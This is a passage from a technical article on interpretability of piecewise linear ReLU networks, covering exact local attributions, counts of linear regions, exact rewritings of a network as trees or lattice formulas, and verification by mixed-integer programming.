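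The numbers that go into these pictures add up exactly to the output, but the processed pictures do not, and their quality depends on the processing. A version that kept the signs of the shares did better at turning an image of an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worse on the other two tests. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing to suit the application.

Grabska-Barwińska also checked whether exact sums improve explanations. She retrained the classifier ResNet-50 without biases, which preserved over 99% of its performance, and computed each unit's share of the class score in every layer. For a photograph of a gazelle, the original network's class score was 18.3, but the shares in many layers added up to a negative number because the bias shares were missing. In the retrained network, the shares in every layer added up to the class score, 20.2. Signed maps of the shares became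 more accurate, but the best explanations she could get from the network did not improve, and she concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

### A map over inputs alone cannot hold the whole local map

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no explanation that gives one number per input feature can solve the bias problem, because such a saliency map cannot in general be both complete and weakly dependent on the input. A saliency map is complete if one can recover the output from the map and the input. It is weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the local linear map, and is therefore constant within each region. The gradient has the second property but not the first. Gradient times input has neither, since its values vary with the input within a region and leave out the offset.

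In the proof, a local map on D inputs has D + 1 numbers (D slopes and one offset), but a saliency map has only D, so two different local maps must produce the same saliency map. If one could recover the output from the saliency map and the input, these two local maps would give the same output at every input in the region. They would then be the same map, which is a contradiction. The output generally still can't be recovered when the saliency map is allowed to refer to a baseline input. Exceptions include networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

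The counting step requires the saliency map to change continuously with the slopes and offset. Without continuity, the map could store two numbers in one, for instance by interleaving their digits, but few people would accept that as an explanation.

The theorem means that a heatmap with one value per pixel cannot be both exact and constant within a region. An explanation can still have both properties if it gives the full list of slopes and the offset.

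The attributions from integrated gradients, a popular method, can change even where the linear map does not. The method averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies each average by the change in that coordinate, so that the shares add up to the change in output. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1 and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the shares of x1 and x2 are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The output is more sensitive to x1 at all three points, because the second formula applies at each, yet x2 has the larger share at the first point and the shares are equal at the second. The shares describe the whole line from the baseline, which may be what someone wants, rather than the local map.

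### Exact local models compared with fitted ones

The usual alternative to computing a local map is to fit one. LIME, a widely used method, randomly alters the input many times, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Chu and colleagues compared LIME with their own method, OpenBox, which computes the local matrix W and offset b directly, using the formula from the first section. The class probabilities are then softmax(Wx + b). Each row of W contains one class's slopes, which they call decision features. They also report the coefficients of the inequalities that bound the polytope, to explain why this W applies to the input.

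In the title of their paper, "exact" means that an interpretation is mathematically equivalent to the network, so the word refers to outputs and not to internal steps. "Consistent" means that similar inputs receive similar interpretations. OpenBox guarantees consistency only for inputs in the same polytope, which all receive the same interpretation. It does not guarantee consistency across a boundary, as the example of (1.5, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.5) shows.

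Chu and colleagues trained one small network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers, and tested 600 images for each. OpenBox reproduced every prediction, which its method guarantees. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities were outside the range 0 to 1. To measure consistency, they compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. With OpenBox, the cosine similarity was exactly 1 for about half of the images. With LIME, it was significantly lower throughout.

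These results favour OpenBox for reproducing a network's behaviour at an input, but the test was easy. The networks had ten hidden units each. For boots and bags, a single linear classifier reached 99.7% accuracy on test images against the network's 99.9%, so there was little nonlinearity to explain. Even in this test, only about half of the images had exactly the same coefficients as their nearest neighbour, and larger networks usually have far more regions. LIME also has a different purpose, which is to summarise the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood that may span several polytopes.

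Even exact coefficients may be hard to read. Chu and colleagues describe the coefficients of the coat and pullover network as cluttered and possibly hard to understand, and they obtained clearer ones only by training the network with extra constraints. A pixel can also have large coefficients but no effect on the probabilities, because the softmax output doesn't change when all class scores rise equally. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the average over all classes from the weights of the last layer.

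### Knowledge matrices

Armenta arranges the shares from gradient times input in a knowledge matrix, which has one row per class, one column per input coordinate and a final column for the offset, so each row adds up to a class score. For the worked network at (1.5, 1.4), the matrix is the single row (-1.5, 7.0, -1.5). For a standard ImageNet classifier, it has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns, or about 150 million entries, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

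The matrix determines the local map wherever no input coordinate is zero, because dividing each share by its coordinate gives the slope. If a coordinate is zero, its column is zero too and the slope can't be recovered. The local map also determines the matrix, so two networks that compute the same function around an input have the same matrix there, even if their architectures differ. The exception is an input that lies on a boundary of one of the networks. The local map does not determine the hidden activations, because doubling the weights and bias that lead into a ReLU unit and halving the weights that lead out of it changes the unit's activation but not the function. The activations don't determine the local map either, since two networks can have identical activations and outputs at an input but different slopes.

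Armenta presents this as a reason to prefer the matrix to hidden activations. It is a good reason when comparing the functions of two networks, but it also limits the matrix's use for understanding how a network works. The version of the worked network with four hidden units, given in the first section, performs a different computation from the original but has the same matrix at almost every input.

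The matrix also had unfavorable results in two practical tests. The first was detecting adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. On an AlexNet trained on small images, Armenta compared detectors using the knowledge matrix with detectors using the activations of the last hidden layer. The activations did better with five of the six detectors and against all 16 attacks. In the second test, Armenta used the matrix to search for counterfactuals, changes to an image that would alter the network's output in a desired way. None of 54 attempts on large ImageNet networks succeeded. Armenta does not claim that the matrix is a good attribution and did not run the standard tests for one.

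### Shares depend on what counts as zero

Gradient times input measures every coordinate from zero, and the choice of zero is often arbitrary. Suppose we replace x2 in the worked network with u = x2 - 1 and adjust the biases so that the outputs stay the same. At (1.4, 1.5) the slopes are still 2 and 2, but u is 0.5, so the second input's share falls from 3.0 to 1.0 and the offset rises from -1.5 to 0.5. The first input's share stays at 2.8, which was slightly smaller than the second's before the change and is nearly three times as large after it.

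As Armenta notes, Kindermans and colleagues proved that integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, can change in the same way. For images, preprocessing often moves zero from black to the average colour of the training images. A pixel of exactly that colour then has a share of zero, even if the network relies on its colour. The slopes don't have this problem because they don't depend on where zero is.

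People often read a share as the effect of removing an input, which is a different quantity. The next table compares gradient times input with integrated gradients from (0, 0) and with the drop in output when we set one input to zero and keep the other:

| | x1 and x2 at (1.5, 1.4) | x1 and x2 at (1.4, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | -1.5 and 7.0 | 2.8 and 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | -2.53 and 6.03 | 1.83 and 1.97 |
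| Drop when set to zero | 2.7 and 7.0 | 2.8 and 7.2 |

At (1.5, 1.4), removing x1 lowers the output by 2.7, although its share is -1.5. The slope of -1 applies only while x1 falls from 1.5 to 1.4. Then h2 turns off, and the slope is 2 as x1 falls from 1.4 to 0. Integrated gradients also gives x1 the wrong sign, because the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.4) never crosses the boundary x1 = x2.

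The removal effects are similar at the two inputs, but they add up to about 10, more than twice the output, because the inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues prove that no method in their comparison, which includes all three in the table, can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent interactions. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a photographed bicycle, which is still recognisable after losing any one pixel but not after losing its wheels and chain.

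Ancona and colleagues measured how well each method predicts the effect of removing sets of inputs, using 100 random sets for each of 1,000 examples. Removing inputs one at a time predicted the effect best for small sets, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better for large ones. All methods agreed when applied to a very shallow film-review classifier, which behaved almost like a linear model. On the image classifier Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the effect wrong.

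*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a stronger negative result, that complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, can be no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input if the class of possible models is rich enough. For a function f of one input, for example, completeness forces the input's attribution to equal f(x) - f(0). A function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 therefore gets the same attribution as one that rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1, although increasing x would raise the first and lower the second. The slope at x distinguishes them, but it is reliable only within the linear region containing x.

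Exactness does little to single out these shares. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that an attribution for d inputs has d unknowns and only one output to match, so infinitely many divisions add up correctly. Researchers narrow the choice with further axioms, such as requiring that an input the model ignores get zero, but Wang and colleagues caution that satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a meaningful explanation.

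Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the risk with a network they trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. The network's activation was a version of leaky ReLU, so gradient times input describes its local map exactly. In the sequence they plot, gradient times input misses GATA, but DeepLIFT highlights both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues invented DeepLIFT, and the example is only an illustration, but they knew what determined the right answer.

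### Small changes to the input can change the explanation

The jump between (1.5, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.5) matters because an input to a deep network may have many boundaries close by. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) finds that the gradients of deep ReLU networks without skip connections come to resemble white noise. Skip connections reduce the effect considerably.

Armenta compared images with their adversarial versions using coherence, the squared ratio of the change in class scores to the change in the knowledge matrix. Changing one pixel without leaving the region gives a coherence of exactly 1. Between the two inputs of the worked network, the output changes by 0.3 and the matrix by 5.87, so the coherence is 0.003.

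Armenta used six attack methods, with up to 200 image pairs each, on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The median coherence on these networks ranged from 0.01 to 0.23, so the matrix typically changed two to ten times as much as the scores. AlexNet and VGG reached higher values for some attacks, up to 1.72. The attacks ranked in nearly the same order on all six networks tested, but Armenta attributes this to how far each attack pushes the image past the decision boundary.

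These attacks are meant to change the predicted class, so the explanation should change somewhat too. A change in the explanation is more troubling when the prediction stays the same. According to Armenta, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that small perturbations can cause this in gradient times input and integrated gradients, and traced the effect to the boundaries between regions. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues made the explanation resemble a target picture of their choice by altering images almost imperceptibly, while keeping the network's output nearly constant.

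An exact method cannot prevent this manipulation, because the manipulated explanation is also correct. It describes the local map at the altered image as accurately as the original explanation described the one at the original image. Anyone who uses gradient explanations to audit a system therefore has to consider who chose the input. The choice of network raises a related problem, since Armenta proves that two networks can have knowledge matrices that are arbitrarily far apart even when their outputs agree everywhere to within any given tolerance.

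### What averaging gains and gives up

A common reply is to average over neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. We can calculate the result for the worked network if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate:

| | At (1.5, 1.4) | At (1.4, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slopes | -1 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
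| Averaged slopes | 0.32 and 3.66 | 0.66 and 3.32 |
| Averaged slopes times input, plus averaged offset | 4.12 | 4.42 |
| Output | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The averaged slopes hardly change between the two inputs, so a small perturbation can no longer reverse the explanation. But the sums are no longer exact, and the averaged slope of x1 at (1.5, 1.4) is positive although a slight increase in x1 lowers the output. Armenta notes that neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients determines the local map, because different slopes can have the same average.

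The explanation also depends on the width of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01, nearly all the noisy copies stay on their own side of the boundary, so the averages are almost the same as the exact slopes and still jump there. With very wide noise, most of the copies may be inputs that the network would never receive in practice. The right width depends on the range of inputs the explanation is supposed to cover, and cannot be determined from piecewise linearity alone.

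Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation of it, when computing the explanation. This also makes the slopes change gradually, but the explanation is then exact for the smoothed network, not the one in use. Near a boundary, the two networks' slopes can have opposite signs, as the comparison of ReLU and SiLU in the third section showed.

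## How far does one local explanation reach, and how many would be needed?

For a single input, the reach of the local map is easy to calculate. Within a polytope every unit's sum is an affine function of the input, so dividing the size of the sum by the length of its gradient gives the distance to the flat surface where the sum would be zero. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the nearest boundary. In the two-unit network at (1.5, 1.4), the sums are 1.9 and 0.1 and both gradients have length √2, which gives distances of 1.34 and 0.07. The local map is therefore exact for any change to the input shorter than 0.07. (A later unit's boundary may bend before it reaches the surface calculated for it, but the smallest distance is always correct.)

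Covering every possible input takes one local map for each linear region. Counting the regions is much harder, except when the network has a single hidden layer.

### The count for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each unit has one flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs. Suppose the lines are in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Random weights satisfy this with probability 1. The first line divides the plane into two regions. It also cuts the second line into two pieces, each of which splits an existing region, making four. The first two lines cut the third into three pieces, which bring the total to seven.

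The same argument works for n units and d inputs. The n - 1 earlier boundaries divide the new one, which has d - 1 dimensions, into R(n-1, d-1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two:

R(n, d) = R(n-1, d) + R(n-1, d-1)

Without any units there is one region, and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n units. For n = 3 and d = 2 this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, one fewer than the eight on/off patterns of three units. Eight units with two inputs give 37, the number in the Jane Street example.

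With n units and d inputs, every pattern occurs if d is at least n, so the count is 2^n. Hanin and Rolnick note that the count is close to n^d/d! when n is much larger than d.

### Why depth can multiply regions

If someone folds a sheet of paper several times and makes one cut, the unfolded sheet has many cuts. A deep network can reuse its boundaries in the same way. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two ReLUs that computes

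t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) - 4·ReLU(x - 0.5)

The function t rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It gives x and 1 - x the same value, so it folds the interval in half and stretches the result to full length. Any kink that a later layer adds then appears on both sides of the fold. Applying t twice produces two peaks and four straight pieces. Applying it ten times produces 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces with 20 units, whereas a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces.

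With d inputs, a layer of n units can fold each coordinate into ⌊n/d⌋ segments, where the brackets mean rounding down. It then maps ⌊n/d⌋^d boxes onto the same box. In 2014 Montúfar and colleagues used this to prove a lower bound on the largest number of regions a ReLU network can have, which Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, restates. For L hidden layers of widths n_1, ..., n_L, all at least d, the maximum is at least

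⌊n_1/d⌋^d · ... · ⌊n_(L-1)/d⌋^d · (C(n_L, 0) + ... + C(n_L, d))

The first factors count the folded copies, and the last is the one-layer count for the final hidden layer. For three inputs and four layers of 32 units, the formula gives about 5.5 trillion regions, while a network with all 128 units in one layer can have at most 349,633.

### Typical networks have far fewer regions

The bound applies to the best possible choice of weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that when weights are random, as they are at initialisation, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and to the number of units, regardless of how the units are arranged in layers.

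The last kink-producing unit in the ten-layer folding network has to switch 512 times between x = 0 and x = 1, so its sum must cross zero 512 times. That requires very steep slopes or very well-coordinated weights. In a random network with moderate slopes, each unit typically switches only a few times along a segment, so it adds only a few pieces. Folding is also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar network, most of its pieces disappeared.

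Training could in principle create the folds, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks reached 95% to 98% accuracy. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started out very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data. In their paper on activation patterns, they counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. A network with N units started with about N²/2 regions, and this number also changed little during training.

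Hanin and Rolnick also measured the distance to the nearest boundary at 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the MNIST data. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and real images gave similar results. For N = 192 units, that is 0.002 to 0.008. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a distance of 0.008 is the same as changing one pixel by two steps. An exact local explanation of such a network is therefore guaranteed to hold only for changes too small to see, although it may hold for much larger changes in most directions. The average is also a poor guide to any one image, because the distances in a network with four layers of 16 units varied over many orders of magnitude.

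For whole input spaces, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume, in a large enough cube, is at most (TN)^d/d! when N is at least d, where T is a constant that depends on the distribution of weights and biases. Depth can affect this bound only through T. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of the experiments, and that Tseran and Montúfar found similar results for maxout networks.

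"Few" here means few compared with the maximum. When a network has fewer units than inputs, the bound is 2^N, the number of possible activation patterns for N units. A single layer of 192 units with 784 inputs and weights in general position reaches this bound, with 2^192 regions, or about 6 × 10^57. The counts along lines and planes are manageable because a line or plane misses almost all of these regions. A complete list of local maps is infeasible for an image classifier, even if the network is typical.

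### The training objective also matters

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares seven ways to train the same encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. Three use labels. The other four are self-supervised, meaning they learn without labels by giving similar features to altered versions of the same image. SimCLR and MoCo also push the features of different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not.

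The study counts regions on a plane through three images from different classes. It uses SplineCam, a tool by Humayun and colleagues that computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice. The second dataset, FashionMNIST, contains pictures of clothing.

| Training method | Regions, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Regions, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (labels) | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
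| SupCon (labels) | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| Triplet loss (labels) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

On FashionMNIST, the classifier has almost ten times as many regions as SimCLR, so the architecture alone does not determine the count, even within one plane. Training also changed the counts more than Hanin and Rolnick observed, with SupCon's rising by 137% on MNIST within ten epochs (passes through the data).

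Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy, and that region measurements can reliably indicate a model's quality. "Comparable" overstates the self-supervised methods' accuracy on MNIST, where they trail the classifier by 4 to 22 percentage points. The results in the table support the second conclusion even less. MoCo has twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST but is 17 points less accurate, and SimSiam and BYOL have nearly equal counts but differ by 11 points in accuracy.

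### Listing the regions

The simplest way to list a network's regions is to test every on/off pattern of its units, but N units have 2^N patterns, and most may match no input. Joyce and Verschelde instead search a tree of patterns layer by layer. They also store the linear function for each region they find, which makes later predictions in that region faster.

AffineLens, the program by Wei and colleagues, lists all regions inside a bounded box. It relies on linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The procedure for one layer is as follows:

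1. For each unit, check whether its sum can be zero anywhere in the current region. If it cannot, the unit is always on or always off there and the program can ignore it.
2. Take the cell around a starting point, where the cells are the pieces into which the remaining boundaries cut the region. Record the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it.
3. Cross each wall of the cell and check whether there is a cell on the other side. Add any new one to a queue.
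4. Repeat from the next cell in the queue until none is left.

The program then treats each cell as a region for the next layer. The walk reaches every cell because the region is convex, so a straight line between any two cells stays inside it. If the line is shifted slightly, it crosses the boundaries one at a time. Random sampling doesn't guarantee full coverage and easily misses small regions.

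In the enlarged worked network, where h3 = ReLU(2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5), the first layer gives four wedges. The boundary of h3 splits two of them, so the program would return six cells. The function has only five linear regions, because the output is zero in two neighbouring cells. The procedure counts polytopes rather than linear regions because it never compares the maps of neighbouring cells.

For L layers of w units and d inputs, the worst-case cost is of the order of

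w^(dL+1)·L·T

where T is the time to solve one linear program. For four layers of 32 units and four inputs, that would be about 10^26 linear programs. The trained network of this size had 2,294,901 regions, the most that Wei and colleagues report, so the worst case is far too pessimistic. But the number of inputs is in the exponent, and their full counts stop at five inputs, with a single layer of at most 64 units.

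Wei and colleagues conclude that depth significantly increases the number of regions. However, their experiments on depth keep the width fixed, so deeper networks also have more units. The pattern is different when their results are arranged by the total number of units. The second column gives the maximum number of regions that any choice of weights could produce with three inputs. This value is exact for one layer and a lower bound for several.

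| Hidden layers | Attainable, 3 inputs | Found, 3 inputs | Found, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32 units | 5,489 | 1,864 | 10,663 |
| 2 of 16 units | 87,125 | 1,077 | 11,937 |
| 1 of 64 units | 43,745 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| 2 of 32 units | 5.5 million | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| 4 of 16 units | 1.4 billion | 10,524 | 163,502 |

The shallow and deep networks have similar numbers of regions when they have the same number of units, as Hanin and Rolnick's results would suggest. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues may have trained the two sets of networks on different data. They also count only regions inside the box where every input lies between -1 and 1. For their one-layer networks, this box contains between a quarter and a half of the regions that the formula gives for the whole space.

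Skip connections can increase the number of regions without adding units. In networks with two inputs and four skip connections, Wei and colleagues found 21,263 regions after 5,000 epochs, compared with 7,026 when they removed the connections. The count with connections was 5,658 after 100 epochs, so it grew during training here too. Part of this growth may come from boundaries moving into the box. Widening an early layer also increased the count more than widening a late one, at least during the first 50 epochs.

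For image networks, AffineLens shows only two-dimensional slices along two randomly chosen input coordinates. Convolutional networks have more regular, grid-like patterns in these slices than fully connected ones. SplineCam is also limited to two-dimensional slices by design. A slice can show exactly how a network divides the plane through three photographs, but almost every point on that plane is a blend of the three that no camera would produce. A plane also crosses only about 18,000 regions of a network with N = 192 units, by the estimate N²/2.

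### Counting is hard in the worst case

Stargalla and colleagues prove that no efficient method can count the regions of every network unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false. Even with one hidden layer, it is easy to decide whether there is more than one region but hard to count them exactly. The formula for one layer is quick to evaluate, but it assumes general position, which the hard cases violate.

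For example, three inputs and units that compute ReLU(x1 - x2), ReLU(x2 - x3) and ReLU(x1 - x3) give six regions, one for each way to rank three different numbers. The formula would give eight, but some combinations of on and off units are impossible. If x1 exceeds x2 and x2 exceeds x3, the third unit has to be on. The same construction works for any set of points joined by links, with one input per point and one unit per link. The regions then correspond to the ways of giving every link a direction without creating a loop, and counting those is a known hard problem.

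Deciding whether a network's function has more than one linear region is already hard with two hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by translating a logical formula into a network whose output is zero except for a small bump around each combination of true and false values that satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the network has a second region is then as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a network has more than one activation pattern is trivial, because any first-layer unit with a non-zero weight creates at least two.

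Approximate counting is no easier. With three hidden layers, the bumps can be shaped so that a formula with n variables and k solutions gives exactly 1 + k·2^n regions. The network then has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^n + 1 if it has any, so even an estimate that could be wrong by almost that factor would be enough to determine whether a solution exists. Memory is less of an obstacle than time, since counting requires only polynomial memory under three of the six definitions of a region.

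These theorems concern specially built networks and do not prove that the linear regions of trained networks are hard to count. For a trained image classifier, the more immediate problem is the length of the list of local explanations.

### What a count misses

Two functions with the same number of regions can differ greatly in how hard they are to describe. The folding network with ten layers and the function that joins 1,025 evenly spaced points on the curve x² both have 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. The second function differs from x² by less than 0.0000003, so "it squares its input" describes all 1,024 pieces very accurately. The slope of the folding network switches between 1,024 and -1,024 at every kink. The sizes of all the changes in slope add up to about 2.1 million for the folding network and about 2 for the approximation of x².

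The same comparison is possible in any ReLU network. When a single unit switches on, the change in the local matrix is the output's slope with respect to that unit's value times the gradient of the unit's sum. In the two-unit network, h2 has output weight -3 and its sum has gradient (1, -1), so switching it on adds (-3, 3) and turns the slopes (2, 2) into (-1, 5). If the output weight were -0.003, the slopes would become (1.997, 2.003). The network would still have four regions, but the two formulas that apply when h2 is off would give its output to within 0.03 wherever x1 and x2 differ by less than 10.

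One map can also apply in several separate regions. Stargalla and colleagues give the example

max(0, x1) + max(0, -x2) - max(0, x1 - x2)

which is zero in two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These are two regions if regions have to be connected in their interiors, but they need only one formula. According to Stargalla and colleagues, Zanotti showed that with d inputs the number of such regions grows at most like the number of distinct maps to the power d + 1. The list of formulas can therefore be much shorter than the list of regions.

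Most regions may also contain no input that anyone cares about. A test set of 10,000 images can occupy at most 10,000 regions, so 10,000 local maps are enough to account for every output on it, even in a network with 10^57 regions. Fewer are needed if some images share a map. In Chu and colleagues' small classifiers, about half of the images shared a map with their nearest neighbour.

Some researchers therefore measure regions where the data lie. The survey mentions work by Tiwari and Konidaris that applies Hanin and Rolnick's results to data manifolds, the curved surfaces near which real inputs are thought to cluster. Wei and colleagues describe Patel and Montúfar's local complexity, a measure that uses the density of regions over the distribution of inputs. In a count over the whole space, a tiny region far from any real image counts as much as a region that contains half the data. With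 such a measure, even thousands of these tiny regions add almost nothing.

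## Can the whole function be written out, or its properties proved?

Anyone with a piecewise linear network's weights can rewrite the network as a list, a tree or a formula with exactly the same outputs, but the result may be far too long to read. A proof instead settles one question about the function, such as whether any small change to a photograph can alter the predicted class, without anyone having to read the function.

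### Four exact rewritings

The two-unit network computes y = 2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2). The table in the first section already rewrites it as a list of regions with one formula each:

p1 = -x1 + 5·x2 - 1.5 (both units on)

p2 = 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 1.5 (only h1 on)

p3 = -3·x1 + 3·x2 + 0.5 (only h2 on)

p4 = 0.5 (neither on)

A decision tree reaches the same formulas by a series of tests. The root tests whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1, both branches then test whether x1 exceeds x2, and each of the four leaves holds one formula. In 2022 Aytekin described how to translate neural networks in general into such trees. Each test checks the sign of one unit's sum. In later layers the formula for that sum depends on the results of the earlier tests, so the tests differ between branches. In the enlarged network, which adds h3 = ReLU(y), the last test is -x1 + 5·x2 >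 1.5 on one branch and x1 - x2 < 1/6 on another. On the other two branches y is at least 0.5, so h3 needs no test, and the tree has six leaves.

A lattice form combines the formulas using only minima and maxima:

y = max(min(p1, p2), min(p3, p4))

At (2, 1) the four formulas give 1.5, 4.5, -2.5 and 0.5, so y is max(1.5, -2.5) = 1.5. We don't need to work out which region the input is in.

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) gives the general recipe. For each region, it takes the minimum of all formulas that are at least as large as the region's own formula throughout that region. The function is the maximum of these minima. This works if the list of regions and their formulas has the lattice property, which means that for any two regions i and j, some formula is no larger than i's formula throughout region i and no smaller than j's formula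 throughout region j. Without this property, one region's minimum can exceed the function's value in another region. Splitting regions along the lines where two formulas are equal eventually fixes this, but makes the list longer.

The fourth rewriting uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not a" has the value 1 - a, and "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b - 1). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, h1 is exactly "x1 and x2", and h2 is exactly "x1 and not x2". The constant 0.5 requires a trick. A statement Z that is equivalent to its own negation can only have the value 0.5, so the translation adds this equivalence as a side condition. Where h1 is off, the output, with negative values set to zero, is then

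Z and not h2 and not h2 and not h2

which equals max(0, 0.5 - 3·h2). In ordinary logic it would be pointless to repeat "not h2", but here each repetition subtracts h2 once more. Someone who read the formula as an ordinary sentence would miss the coefficient of 3.

### How long do the results get?

Preto and Finger's algorithm produces the list of regions for networks with inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU hidden units and outputs clipped to the same range. Like the programs in the previous section, it works through the on/off patterns layer by layer. Each output value may be clipped to 0, clipped to 1 or left alone, so a network with N hidden units and one output would give 3·2^N entries. To avoid listing them all, the algorithm abandons a branch as soon as its inequalities contradict each other. If the finished list has the lattice property, it can be translated into the lattice form or into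 logic in polynomial time.

They ran the algorithm on 1,100 networks with random weights, at most ten inputs and at most 50 hidden units. The longest list came from a network with five layers of ten units. It had 1,852 regions, far fewer than the 3.4 × 10^15 entries that the algorithm would produce without pruning. But the formulas in that list have over 20,000 coefficients, not counting the inequalities that define the regions, and the network has only 561 weights and biases.

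The average number of regions grew gradually with the number of layers and steeply with their width. Networks with 50 units in ten layers of five had at most 228 regions. The wider networks also had more inputs, which can itself increase the number of regions, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of width.

The lattice property failed in only one of the 1,100 networks. That network had 25 hidden units and 91 regions, and 36 pairs of regions violated the condition. So for small random networks, the length of the list is a much bigger obstacle than the lattice property. Preto and Finger expect scaling problems with real-world networks, and they did not test trained networks.

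### Does an unreadable formula explain anything?

Preto and Finger call the list of regions more interpretable than the usual diagram of units and weights. This is plausible for the two-unit network, whose list has four lines. For longer lists, the list's exactness is not enough to support the claim, because the weights also describe the function exactly.

The tree has a similar weakness. Ordinary decision trees are readable because each test concerns one feature, such as a patient's age. In a tree made from an image classifier, a single test may weigh 784 pixels. An input's path through the tree also adds no information, since it consists of the activation pattern and the sums that produced it. Some tests may be irrelevant. For example, the tree for the four-unit version of the worked network, given in the first section, tests whether -x1 + 5·x2 is positive, although the formulas are the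 same either way. The lattice form leaves out the units, so it cannot show how the network reaches its output.

A program can still use a long formula, for example to check whether the output can exceed some value c. A minimum exceeds c only where all of its formulas do, so the check requires one linear program for each minimum in the lattice form, or two for the two-unit network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks that already have a lattice form, with 8 to 64 affine functions each, for which special fast algorithms exist. For other networks, writing out the form first may take longer than answering the question directly.

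### Turning a question into an optimisation problem

Suppose the two-unit network assigns an input to class A if y exceeds 0.3 and to class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.6) gives y = 0.7, so it belongs to class A. The inputs reached by moving each coordinate by at most 0.1 form a box, and they all belong to class A if the smallest value of y in the box is above 0.3.

Everything in this problem is linear except the two ReLUs. Let z be a unit's sum and y its output, and suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on:

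y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z - l·(1 - a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z, so the first requires z to be at least zero. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be zero, so the second requires z to be at most zero. The four inequalities therefore describe ReLU exactly. Together with the affine equations for the sums, they form a mixed-integer program, for which general-purpose solvers exist.

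In the example, the sum in h1 lies between -0.1 and 0.3, and the sum in h2 lies between -0.3 and 0.1. The solver finds a minimum of 0.4 at (0.6, 0.5), which proves that the class cannot change. For a network with many classes, we take each rival class in turn and minimise the winning class's score minus the rival's. If a minimum is negative, the solver's solution is a counterexample, an input in the box that the network classifies differently.

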